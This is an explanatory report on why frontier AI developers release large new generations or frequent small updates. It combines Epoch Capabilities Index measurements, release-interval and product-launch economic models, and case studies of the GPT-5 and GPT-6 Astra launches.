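# Why AI Developers Release Large New Generations or Frequent Small Updates

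## What counts as a large or a small step

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers improve these models continuously and must decide whether to save the improvements for a large new version or release them in many small updates. Publicity, investment and the chance of overtaking rivals favor waiting, while revenue and the need to keep customers favor small updates. In late 2026 the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, followed by Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

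### From training to release

Developers build a frontier model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, which is a long and expensive computation. In the second, developers turn the model into a usable product by training it on example conversations, ratings of its answers and, increasingly since 2024, problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training on checkable problems, a form of reinforcement learning, helped produce "reasoning models," which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

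A half-finished pretraining run is of little use to customers. Further training is easier to divide into steps, because a developer can return to the same pretrained model several times and get a somewhat better version each time. Developers seldom disclose whether a new version comes from a new pretraining run, so outsiders often cannot tell.

Once a model is ready, the developer tests it, documents its abilities and risks, and offers it through an app or as a paid service for other companies' software. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone can run it. Access may widen in stages. For example, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The release interval is the time between a developer's consecutive public releases.

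### Three meanings of a big leap

When people call a new model a big leap, they may be talking about what the developer trained, what it released or what it chose to call the product. A capability step is the difference in ability between one model and the one before it, whatever their names. Suppose a developer trains four models in a row that score 150, 152, 154 and 156 on some scale, and releases only the first and the last. The public sees a single step of 6 points, even though no step inside the company was larger than 2.

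A generation is a model that its developer presents as a major new version, usually with a new whole number, such as GPT-6 after GPT-5. A point release is an update that its developer presents as an improvement within a generation, such as 5.1 after 5. No outside body sets a threshold for either, so a company can put a new whole number on a modest improvement or a new decimal on a large one.

Trained models and released products do not match one to one either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as its Claude Mythos 5, with new safety guardrails for public use. A company can also use a model that it has not released. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum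 computing. The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best unreleased model and its best public one. A newsletter item about one proof is some evidence that such a gap exists, but almost no evidence of its size.

### Measuring a step

Comparing steps takes a common scale, and single benchmarks (the standardized tests on which developers report scores) make a poor one. Early models fail nearly everything on a hard benchmark and later models pass nearly everything, so each test can tell models apart only for a while. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that they are related by an S-shaped curve:

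expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A statistical fit estimates all these numbers together, so a benchmark's difficulty is calculated from the results rather than set by hand. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI also drew straight lines through the scores of models that set a record on release. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best models overall have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which split the data at April 2024, put the two rates at about 8 and 15. The 14-point rate is based on data from September 2026, and later scores are consistent with it. Extending the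 line to late October gives a score of about 167, with a 90% range from 164 to 173. Mantell and Stewart reported that month's top score, 169, for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A developer that keeps pace with this trend and releases one model a year takes a step of 14 points with each release. If it instead releases one every seven weeks, each step is 14 × 7/52, or about 1.9 points, but the total after a year is the same. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with 150 points would get half the questions right. A step of 1.9 points would raise that to about 59%, and a step of 14 points to about 94%.

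ECI gains can also be converted into the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of this horizon when the ECI was launched. If that still holds, the yearly step makes the horizon about seven times as long and the seven-week step makes it about 30% longer.

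OpenAI's releases after GPT-5 come close to the seven-week case. These are the scores that Epoch AI gives for them, leaving out the small versions and the costlier "Pro" ones:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
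| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 158.7 | +2.2 |

That is five updates in 37 weeks, averaging 1.7 points each. The steps vary in size, and some of that variation is probably noise. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 alone, 156.4 to 161.5, is wider than any step in the table. A single small step is therefore hard to distinguish from no change, although the total gain from all five is clear enough.

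Frequent releases can also distort measurements of overall progress. A developer that publishes each improvement immediately raises the record earlier and more often than one that does the same work but releases it all together later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drew lines between successive record-holders so that more frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress, and still found an acceleration after 2024.

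The same scale helps to define a lead as the time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, but the frontier moves in jumps, so points convert only roughly into time. A lead can also depend on the index. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index.

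### Where names and steps part ways

GPT-5.5 scores 8 or 9 points higher than GPT-5, depending on which of Epoch's data sets one uses. At the current trend, the frontier as a whole takes more than half a year to advance that far. GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the first scores of 166 and 162 that Lee gave in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By the definitions above, GPT-5.5 is a point release and GPT-6 Astra a new generation, yet the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

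OpenAI's o1 is harder to classify because its name fell outside the GPT numbering. Between March 2023 and August 2024, the company's main models rose only from 126 points to 129, all under the name GPT-4 or a variant of it. The preview of o1 scored about 136 in September 2024, and the full version scored about 143 in December. These two steps of roughly 7 points within four months began the faster trend that has held since. GPT-4.5, which did get a higher number in February 2025, scored 5 points below o1.

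The o1 episode also explains why GPT-5 can look like either a large or a small step. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier with a score of 147.5. This report counts the 2.5 points as the capability step because o3-pro was the company's best existing model. That small gain may be part of why the launch disappointed many people.

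Even if we ignore version names, the size of a step depends on the benchmark used to measure it. GPT-6 Astra at first performed about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis then replaced one of the index's tests with a harder version and added another on automating office workflows. On the revised index, the same two models were 6 points apart, with GPT-6 Astra at 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.

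ECI scores also change over time, because each new result changes the fit used to calculate all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's comparison and 169 in October, a change nearly as large as the step that led to its new version number. The difference between scores from different dates can therefore be misleading.

Some improvements hardly register on a capability scale. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did computer tasks more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol and in about 47% less time. A later point release, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That saving may matter more to a customer with a large bill than a higher top score would, but it is still a small capability step because the best available ability did not change.

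High test scores are also an imperfect guide to useful work. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and the tests tend to use tasks with checkable answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that lead the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. The index is best used to compare models with each other, which it does fairly well for steps of 5 points or more.

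### Why step size matters for safety

A developer learns much of what it knows about a new model's dangers from earlier models, including which requests get around the safeguards, what misbehavior looks like in the records, and which tests failed to catch it. Those lessons are more likely to hold for a successor that is 2 points more capable than for one that is 14 points more capable. Small steps also let the developer fix the problems users find before it releases anything much stronger. After a yearly step, the same problems may first appear in a model that can do far more damage. This argument is plausible but unproven, and it holds only if the developer has enough time between releases to learn something and the steps are small in the abilities that could cause harm. An average can hide a jump in one ability. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics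 and 164 in software engineering. The steps also have to be small between the models the developer trains and uses, so a modest version number or public release offers little reassurance if the company's own staff already use a much stronger model.

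## How long one developer gains by waiting between releases

The safety argument favors small steps, but even a developer without rivals also has to consider what each release costs and earns. Improvements earn nothing until customers can use them, which is a reason to release each one immediately. But the developer also spends money on testing, documentation, launch and other work to bring each new version to users. This release cost is a reason to save up several improvements and release them together.

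### The basic trade-off

An example with invented numbers shows how the two sides balance. Suppose a developer improves its model at a steady rate, and each month's progress adds $10 million to monthly revenue once customers have it. Each release costs $20 million, and the developer releases all its progress so far every T months.

If T is two months, no progress is waiting just after a release. Just before the next one, two months of progress are waiting, and they could have been earning $20 million a month. On average, the developer loses $10 million a month by waiting. For an interval of T months, this average is half of 10T, or 5T. The release cost comes to 20/T a month when spread over the interval. Compared with a developer that could release every improvement instantly and for free, the loss in millions of dollars is therefore:

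average monthly loss = 20/T + 5T

| Interval | Release cost per month | Revenue lost per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| 2 months | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 4 months | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| 12 months | $1.7 million | $60 million | $61.7 million |

The total is lowest when its two parts are equal. Setting 20/T equal to 5T gives T = 2. If a release costs $80 million instead, setting 80/T equal to 5T gives T = 4, so quadrupling the cost only doubles the interval. For any release cost F, and any amount v that a month's progress adds to monthly revenue, the best interval is:

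T = √(2F/v)

Warehouse managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with the cost of each order instead of the release cost.

The best interval grows with the square root of the release cost, so a release must cost a great deal to justify a long wait. In this example, a yearly release would be best only if each release cost $720 million, or 36 times the original figure. OpenAI's five updates between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came about 1.7 months apart. That interval would be best if a release cost $14.5 million and a month's progress added $10 million to monthly revenue, or if both figures were ten times as large. OpenAI has not published either number, so we cannot use the formula to judge whether the company chose well.

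The loss also changes little near its lowest point. If the best interval is two months, any interval from 1.5 to 2.7 months keeps the loss within 5% of the minimum, so a developer loses little by misjudging its costs somewhat or moving a launch by two weeks to suit a conference. Waiting a year instead triples the loss.

If the release cost stays the same, faster progress shortens the best interval but makes each capability step larger. Suppose the developer improves its model four times as fast, so that a month's progress adds $40 million to monthly revenue. The best interval then falls from two months to one, but each release contains as much progress as the developer used to make in four months, which is twice the previous step.

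### When a launch is worth something in itself

In the example so far, a release earns money only by giving customers a better model. A launch can also bring press coverage, new users trying the product, or interest from investors. How these benefits affect timing depends on how they grow with the size of the improvement, which in this example is proportional to the time between releases.

Suppose first that every launch brings publicity worth $15 million, however small the improvement. The net cost of a release falls from $20 million to $5 million, and the best interval shortens to one month. If the publicity were worth $20 million or more, the best interval under the formula would be zero, although in practice people would soon stop paying attention to the launches.

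Now suppose launch value is proportional to the step, at $6 million for each month of progress. A two-month step brings in $12 million and a four-month step $24 million. Either way, the developer gains $6 million a month, so the best interval is still two months.

Waiting becomes more attractive only if doubling the step more than doubles the launch value. If a launch is worth $3 million times T squared, a two-month step brings in $12 million and a four-month step $48 million. Averaged over the interval, this is 3T a month, which offsets part of the 5T lost by waiting and raises the best interval to about 3.2 months.

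| Value of a launch | Average monthly loss, in $ millions | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20/T + 5T | 2 months |
| $15 million | 5/T + 5T | 1 month |
| $6 million × T | 20/T + 5T − 6 | 2 months |
| $3 million × T² | 20/T + 2T | 3.2 months |
| $5 million × T² | 20/T | None, since longer is always better |

If launch value is $5 million times T squared, where T is the length of the interval between releases, it fully makes up for the lost revenue, and the developer always gains by waiting longer. The revenue lost over a whole interval also grows with the square of its length, because doubling the wait holds back twice as much progress for twice as long. Launch value has to grow that fast to cancel the loss at every interval.

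In practice, the value of a launch probably has a limit because attention is finite, but it could still jump at some threshold. Suppose small updates go unnoticed but a step of at least six months' progress gets front-page coverage. At a six-month interval, the developer loses about $33.3 million a month before counting the publicity, compared with $20 million at two months. The coverage would have to be worth more than $80 million per launch to justify the wait. Publicity and investment therefore favor a large new generation only if a launch that is twice as big earns more than twice as much, at least over some range of sizes.

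### Which costs lengthen the interval

A developer has to repeat some testing work for every version, however little it has changed, such as running a standard set of safety tests or writing a report. Other testing grows with the amount of new ability to examine. If the developer in the example also spends $4 million on testing for each month of progress, its average monthly loss rises from 20/T + 5T to 20/T + 5T + 4. The loss is $4 million higher at every interval, so the best interval is still two months.

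Only the fixed part of the testing cost therefore gives a developer a reason to release less often. Cutting the fixed release cost from $20 million to $5 million, for example by automating the standard tests, would halve the best interval. The best interval is also shorter if large steps are disproportionately hard to test. With an extra testing cost of $3 million times T squared, it would fall to about 1.6 months.

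A new pretraining run can be a much larger fixed cost, and it counts toward the release cost if the developer runs it specifically for that version. Suppose each month of work on later training adds $10 million to monthly revenue, and each month of work on pretraining methods adds the same amount. A version with only later training costs $20 million to release, while one with a new pretraining run costs $720 million. If we treat the two kinds of progress separately, the formula gives an update every two months and a new pretraining run once a year. A developer can therefore have good reasons to make both frequent small releases and occasional large ones.

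*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models this mixed pattern more formally. In the model, an AI company's technical and reputational standing drifts randomly. The company can make a cheap, easily reversed "patch" or a costlier "pivot" that is harder to undo, such as a new base model. It waits while its standing is between two limits, makes a patch if its standing falls to the lower limit, and makes a pivot if its standing rises to the upper one. Each action moves its standing to a new level, and the company then waits again.

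In Buhai's model, the company also controls how often it publishes results. The model predicts that the company will publish less just before a major release, and that its reported performance will then settle at one of two levels, depending on whether it has made a patch or a pivot. Researchers could check both predictions against release notes and published test results. The model fits the broad pattern of quiet periods, small updates and rarer large changes, but this is weak evidence for it because Buhai designed it to explain that pattern. It also treats patches mainly as a response to decline, whereas OpenAI's point releases after GPT-5 seem to have delivered steady progress, since four of the five raised the company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

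In this model, a company with heavy debt may make a pivot, the larger kind of release, at a time that does not maximize its total value. Debt does not change when it releases patches, as long as a new owner could easily reverse them.

### Launching once before a market closes

The interval formula assumes that a developer keeps releasing models indefinitely. An older approach looks at a single launch. In *New Product Development*, Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996) considered a company, such as a maker of packaged software, computer hardware or consumer electronics, that can sell a new product only until a certain date. The company can launch early with a small improvement or late with a large one, but each month of development leaves one less month to sell the new product.

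Development has two stages in their model, design and process, where process includes making and testing prototypes. The new product's performance depends on the time spent on each:

new performance = old performance + design speed × design time + process speed × process time

Because the gains from the two stages simply add up, the company should spend as much of its time as it can on the stage that improves the product faster. Its share of the market then depends on how its product compares with the rival's:

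market share = own performance / (own performance + rival's performance)

The company earns money from its old product until the launch and from its new one between the launch and the deadline, and it pays for labor during development. Cohen and colleagues gave an example in which the company has no old product, its rival's product has a performance of 1, and the deadline is ten periods away. Development adds 0.2 to the new product's performance each period, and labor costs almost nothing. If the company launches after one period, it has 17% of the market for nine periods and earns 1.5 units of profit. If it launches after eight, it has 62% of the market for only two periods and earns 1.2. It earns the most, about 2.7 units, by launching after about 3.7 periods, which gives it 43% of the market for the remaining 6.3. If the deadline is only five periods away, the best time to launch is after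 2.1, so halving the available time shortens development by less than half.

A company gains most from a large improvement when its rival's product is of middling quality. Each improvement then attracts many customers, so the company should take longer and launch something better. If the rival's product is very poor, even a modest new product wins most customers, and further improvement adds few more. If the rival's product is excellent, even a long project wins so few customers that the extra labor is hardly worthwhile. This result concerns the quality of a rival's existing product, whereas a race between two developers depends on when each expects the other to launch.

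Cohen and colleagues also examined break-even time, the time until a product's total revenue covers the total investment in it. Hewlett-Packard had aimed to halve this time for its new products. In the model, a company that minimizes break-even time launches too early and with too small an improvement, because it ignores what the product earns after breaking even. A fixed launch cost delays the launch date that minimizes break-even time, but it does not change the most profitable date, because the company pays the same amount whenever it launches. In the interval formula, a fixed cost has a large effect because the developer pays it with every release.

 

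Other targets can also distort the decision. According to *An Analysis of Several New Product Performance Metrics*, which uses a similar model, an overly strict launch deadline leads a company to settle for a small improvement, while an overly ambitious performance target can delay the launch until customers have lost interest.

In the model of Cohen and colleagues, faster development always leads to a better product but not always to an earlier launch. If a company is only just fast enough to make a new product worthwhile, a little more speed can make a longer project more profitable. At higher speeds, further increases bring the launch forward. In their example, doubling the speed from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the best launch date from 3.7 periods to 3.1 and raises the product's performance from about 0.7 to 1.2. The interval formula also gives larger steps when progress speeds up, although the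 two approaches can differ on timing.

A company with a good existing product should also wait longer than a newcomer, because the old product earns money in the meantime and stops earning when the new one replaces it. That applies to any AI developer with a popular model, but several of the model's other assumptions do not suit AI:

- The company launches once, whereas AI developers release models repeatedly and can add later whatever they leave out now.
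- The rival's performance never changes, so waiting carries no risk that the rival will pull ahead.
- Demand is constant, while demand for AI has grown quickly.
- The development team has a fixed size, although an AI developer can hire more people or buy more computing power to finish sooner.
- The new product makes the old one worthless, but many customers continue to use older or cheaper AI models.
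- Money earned later is worth as much as money earned now.

The assumption of a fixed deadline is also doubtful, because an AI model loses its appeal when something better appears, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. The theoretical model is most useful for decisions that resemble a single launch, such as how long to continue a large pretraining run before turning the result into a product.

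Models of repeated launches are closer to the AI case. *The Optimal Pace of Product Updates* (Druehl, Schmidt and Souza, 2004) calculates the most profitable interval between releases for 2,187 combinations of costs and market conditions, with products such as Intel's processors as the motivating example. The best interval is shorter when each new generation expands the market faster or when profit margins fall faster after a launch. Differences in the shape of the development cost curve that changed costs by only about 10% could change the pace of releases by more than 50%. This may be because the loss curve has a flat bottom, where many intervals are almost equally profitable and a small change in costs can change which one is best.

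*New-Product Strategy and Industry Clockspeed* adds competition and uncertain demand, and also finds that companies in faster-moving industries should launch more often. How much they should improve the product each time depends on how much small improvements cost relative to large ones. For AI developers, the cost of a new pretraining run relative to further training is therefore central again.

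### Selling upgrades and selling subscriptions

The interval formula assumes that customers start paying for an improvement as soon as they receive it. That is roughly true if they pay monthly or by usage, but not if they buy the software once and keep it, because the seller then has to persuade them to buy again.

Fishman and Rob (2002), in *Product Innovations and Quality-Adjusted Prices*, analyzed a company that sells a durable product, such as a computer, and repeatedly replaces it with a better one. Each launch has a fixed cost F. If t is the time between launches, g(t) the improvement made in that time and r the interest rate, the company can charge this price for each new version:

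price = g(t) × (1 − e^(−rt)) / r

At low interest rates, the price customers will pay for a new version is close to its improvement over the previous version multiplied by the time until the next one. They already own the previous version, so they pay only for the improvement, and only for the time until the next launch, when they face the same choice again.

In the invented example, a two-month step is worth $20 million a month to customers. If they will use it for two months before the next version, the company can charge them $40 million, or $20 million for each month of the interval. A four-month step is worth $40 million a month for four months, so the company can charge $160 million, or $40 million for each month. Revenue per launch grows with the square of the interval, which favors large leaps.

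Interest and slowing progress stop the company from waiting forever. Fishman and Rob found that the best interval satisfies:

(1 − e^(−rt)) × [g(t) − g′(t) × (1 − e^(−rt)) / r] = rF

Here g′(t) is the rate at which the product is still improving at time t. The left side grows as the interval lengthens, so a higher launch cost means a longer interval. (The paper's formal statement of this result reverses the direction, but its proof makes the correct direction clear.) Fishman and Rob assumed that progress slows between launches. If progress is instead steady, as in the invented example, with a launch cost of $20 million and an interest rate of 1% a month, the best interval is about seven and a half months, compared with two months when customers paid continuously.

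Historical figures for computers are consistent with launch costs affecting the time between releases. Fishman and Rob cite studies in which new generations of mainframes appeared about every six years and new minicomputers every two or three. The two markets differed in other ways too, so launch costs may explain only part of the gap.

The effort of upgrading adds to the advantage of large steps. Suppose the $10 million from each month's progress comes from a million customers who each value it at $10 a month. An upgrade with two months of progress, used for two months, is worth $40 to each of them. If installing it and learning the new features takes time worth $50, nobody will buy it, even if it is almost free. An upgrade with four months of progress, used for four months, is worth $160, so the seller can charge up to $110. With a subscription, the company can deliver small improvements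 automatically, without customers having to buy each one.

A seller of one-off licenses may also release new versions more often than is profitable. Sankaranarayanan (2007), in *Innovation and the Durable Goods Monopolist*, showed that customers who expect a new version soon are less likely to buy the current one, so the seller has to lower its price. The seller might earn more by promising to wait, but once most customers own the product, the seller is tempted to release another version anyway. It can solve this problem by giving buyers free access to any new version released within a limited period. This arrangement resembles a short subscription and removes customers' reason to wait.

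Economists disagree about whether one-off sales lead to too many new versions or too few for society as a whole, largely because their models make different assumptions. Ellison and Fudenberg (2000) found in *The neo-Luddite's lament* that a software monopolist may release too many upgrades if old versions cannot open files from new ones, because each person who upgrades makes the old version less useful to everyone else. Fishman and Rob found in *Product innovation by a durable-good monopoly* that releases come too slowly if the seller can neither offer discounts to repeat customers nor make its products wear out sooner. File compatibility matters less for an AI chatbot, which runs on the developer's computers and exchanges ordinary text with its users.

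Subscriptions may also affect how much a company invests in improvement. *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service* (Choudhary, 2007) compares subscriptions with perpetual licenses in a theoretical model. Under most conditions in the model, the publisher invests more in development when it sells subscriptions, which leads to better software and higher profits.

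Large software companies began moving in this direction before modern AI products existed. *New Features Free of Charge?* (Brecko, 2016) describes how Microsoft introduced Office 365 as a subscription with free updates in 2011, and how Adobe stopped selling permanent licenses to new versions of its Creative Suite in 2013. After these changes, the companies had less need to persuade customers to buy each new version. The changes were also likely to reduce the cost of supporting old versions, which need security fixes and must work with new operating systems.

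Customers do not always want the newest version, even for free. Brecko studied subscriptions at a large, unnamed software company that released new versions of its products every year and let subscribers upgrade at no charge. Many kept their old version when they renewed. Most customers valued the new versions, but those who valued the product most and cared least about its price did not. The company therefore could not profit by charging extra for the latest features. The published version of *New Features Free of Charge?* still concludes that this mix of preferences favors a product with automatic upgrades.

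AI customers can have similar reasons to stay with an old model. If a new model responds differently to the same instructions, a business that has built software around the old one has to test that software again. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping old models available, but this makes frequent releases more expensive. If the developer in the invented example supports every replaced model for a year at $1 million a month, each release costs another $12 million, and the best interval between releases rises from two months to about two and a half.

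## What a dramatic new generation earns in attention and investment

Existing customers are only part of the audience for a new model. Journalists, investors and people who have never used the product also follow launches. Their interest gives a developer a reason to wait only if a launch twice as large earns more than twice as much. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Attention grows faster than the capability step, so one step of 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) attracts more of it than seven steps of 2 points put together.
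2. Small releases use attention up, because each one makes the later, larger model look less new.
3. Attention brings in users or capital.

A developer that accepts all three claims has a reason to save its improvements for a large launch. But if small releases don't reduce the attention a large launch gets, the developer can do both. And if that attention brings in neither users nor capital, it is hardly worth the revenue lost by waiting.

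### GPT-5 after two years of smaller releases

GPT-4 set a high standard for its successor. It was so much better than GPT-3.5 that companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built it into their products, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised expectations further when he said GPT-4 "kind of sucks" and promised that GPT-5 would be smarter, as Windows Central's *OpenAI might skip GPT‑6 entirely* recalls. The wait made those expectations harder to meet, and OpenAI had already used the name GPT-4.5. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued that after so long GPT-5 needed to attract a lot of attention.

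OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Altman called it a major upgrade and "very AGI-like," referring to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. On the same day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) judged it more of an incremental update than a breakthrough. Wildeford's *GPT-5* found that the model scored about the same as Google's and xAI's models on graduate-level science questions and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on a set of visual puzzles. Its gain in advanced mathematics followed the existing trend.

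The launch also went badly. OpenAI showed mislabeled charts and buggy demonstrations, as Interconnects noted. It also withdrew GPT-4o, which many people used every day, and some of them found GPT-5 colder. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. A week after the launch, Altman invited reporters to an on-the-record dinner, which Platformer described as damage control, and admitted mistakes in the rollout.

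Altman later gave WIRED another explanation for the disappointment. He said the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement before GPT-5.

The measurements support the second half of this explanation better than the first. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's METR time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. On this measure, the later jump was slightly smaller (4.6 doublings, compared with 5.2) but much larger than the reception suggested. Before GPT-5 launched, o3-pro had already given paying customers about 90% of the ECI gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

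This is the best evidence that small releases use up attention. Interconnects made the same point about the whole industry, saying that progress felt slower because releases had become so frequent and each step so small. But this is only one launch, and the smaller releases are not the only explanation for its reception. Altman's promises would have been hard to meet in any case, and many of the complaints were about the loss of GPT-4o, which had nothing to do with how often OpenAI released models.

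The effect probably also depends on the audience. Journalists, programmers and investors had tried o1 and o3, so little about GPT-5 surprised them. Someone who had used only the free version of ChatGPT could have gone straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning mode, a far larger step. Interconnects expected nearly all such users to be happy with the upgrade. Small releases may therefore reduce the attention specialists pay to a new generation, with little effect on most of the public.

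If OpenAI had held back its reasoning models to make GPT-5 look like a bigger advance, it would have earned nothing from them in the 11 months between the preview of o1 and the launch of GPT-5. It would also have had nothing comparable on sale when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as o1, in January 2025.

The launch seems to have brought in users despite the poor reviews. Altman said that traffic from other companies' software had doubled within 48 hours and that ChatGPT was setting a new record for users every day, according to OODA Loop. These figures come from OpenAI itself, and some of the increase may have been people trying the model once. Geek News Central's *Sam Altman Says Open AI “Totally Screwed Up Some Things* (2025), relaying a CNBC report, named three start-ups, Cursor, Vercel and Factory, that had made GPT-5 the default in some of their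 products within a week. GPT-5 was also cheaper than Anthropic's competing Claude Sonnet, which would have attracted software companies regardless of the reviews.

### GPT-6 and the choice of a name

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI had not yet decided whether to call its upcoming model, code-named Astra, GPT-6 or GPT-5.7, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI全球用户破10亿！全新模型Astra曝光，疑似GPT-6* (2026), a secondhand report on a Chinese news site. If the report is right, OpenAI was choosing whether to launch the same model as a new generation or as a smaller update.

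OpenAI chose the bigger kind of release with GPT-6 Astra. It had been releasing models less often than its rivals, and its models had been involved in an embarrassing attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the launch as an attempt to recover from both. According to *GPT 6*, Altman told a group in late August that Astra would be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the September 3 press briefing with that phrase. Most customers could not use the model yet, as Schoon noted in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* (2026). The announcement still became OpenAI's most-liked launch post, according to the newsletter The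 Algorithmic Bridge.

The difference in attention does not match the difference in capability. GPT-6 Astra's step on the ECI was only 1.5 points larger than GPT-5's, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so the two launches cannot show how attention grows with the size of a step. People may have responded to GPT-6 Astra's ability to operate ordinary software by itself and its help in solving open problems in mathematics, which the index barely measures. The whole-number name and the talk of AGI probably drew attention too.

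If names and claims attract attention, a developer can get it sooner by giving two months of progress a new whole version number. The risk is that people then expect more than the model can do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a modest improvement brings in $15 million of publicity as a point release. Released as a new generation, it brings in $60 million if people think it deserves the name and costs $30 million in goodwill if they don't. If p is the probability that they do, the larger name is worth 60p − 30(1 − p) million dollars on average, which equals $15 million when p is 0.5. The larger name is therefore the better choice only if people are more likely than not to think the release deserves it. A longer wait raises that probability, so it can be worth waiting until the improvement is large enough to justify the name, even if further improvement would add nothing.

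OpenAI had some grounds for calling GPT-6 Astra a new generation. Aidan Clark, one of its researchers, said that the model came from the company's largest training run so far and that tests during pretraining pointed to a bigger jump than the previous model had made. But the first independent results were mixed. According to Latent Space's summary of Artificial Analysis's findings, Astra ranked behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cost 75% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort setting, and did worse than Sol on a test of realistic office work. But it guessed much less often when it did not know an answer. These results became a major source of skepticism because OpenAI's supporters had been talking of total domination. A point release with the same scores would probably have caused less argument.

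A name also means less as the developer uses it more widely. By September 22, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI had given the new number to two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Willison, 2026). This helps customers see which models are current, but it makes the number less useful for judging how much a model has improved. TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* had already observed that rapid releases made each new model less exciting even as people expected more of it.

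### How many users a launch can bring in

A week after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive individual plan, because demand had far exceeded its forecasts, according to 유 (2026) in *이 정도까지 된다고?*, a Korean news report that cites TechCrunch. This is fairly direct evidence that attention can turn into sales, though it is unclear how many of the new subscribers would have signed up anyway for a better model with a plainer name.

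A shortage of chips can limit what a launch earns. Altman said after the GPT-5 launch that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. The Chinese company Moonshot paused new subscriptions for the same reason within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Once a company's chips are all in use, a more exciting launch brings in no more customers until the company finds more chips. A developer could keep chips free for launch day, but they would earn nothing in the meantime. Several smaller launches spread the same demand over the year.

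This limit weakens the case for a large launch most when computing power is scarce. A company that has spare capacity or can rent it quickly could still gain from a surge.

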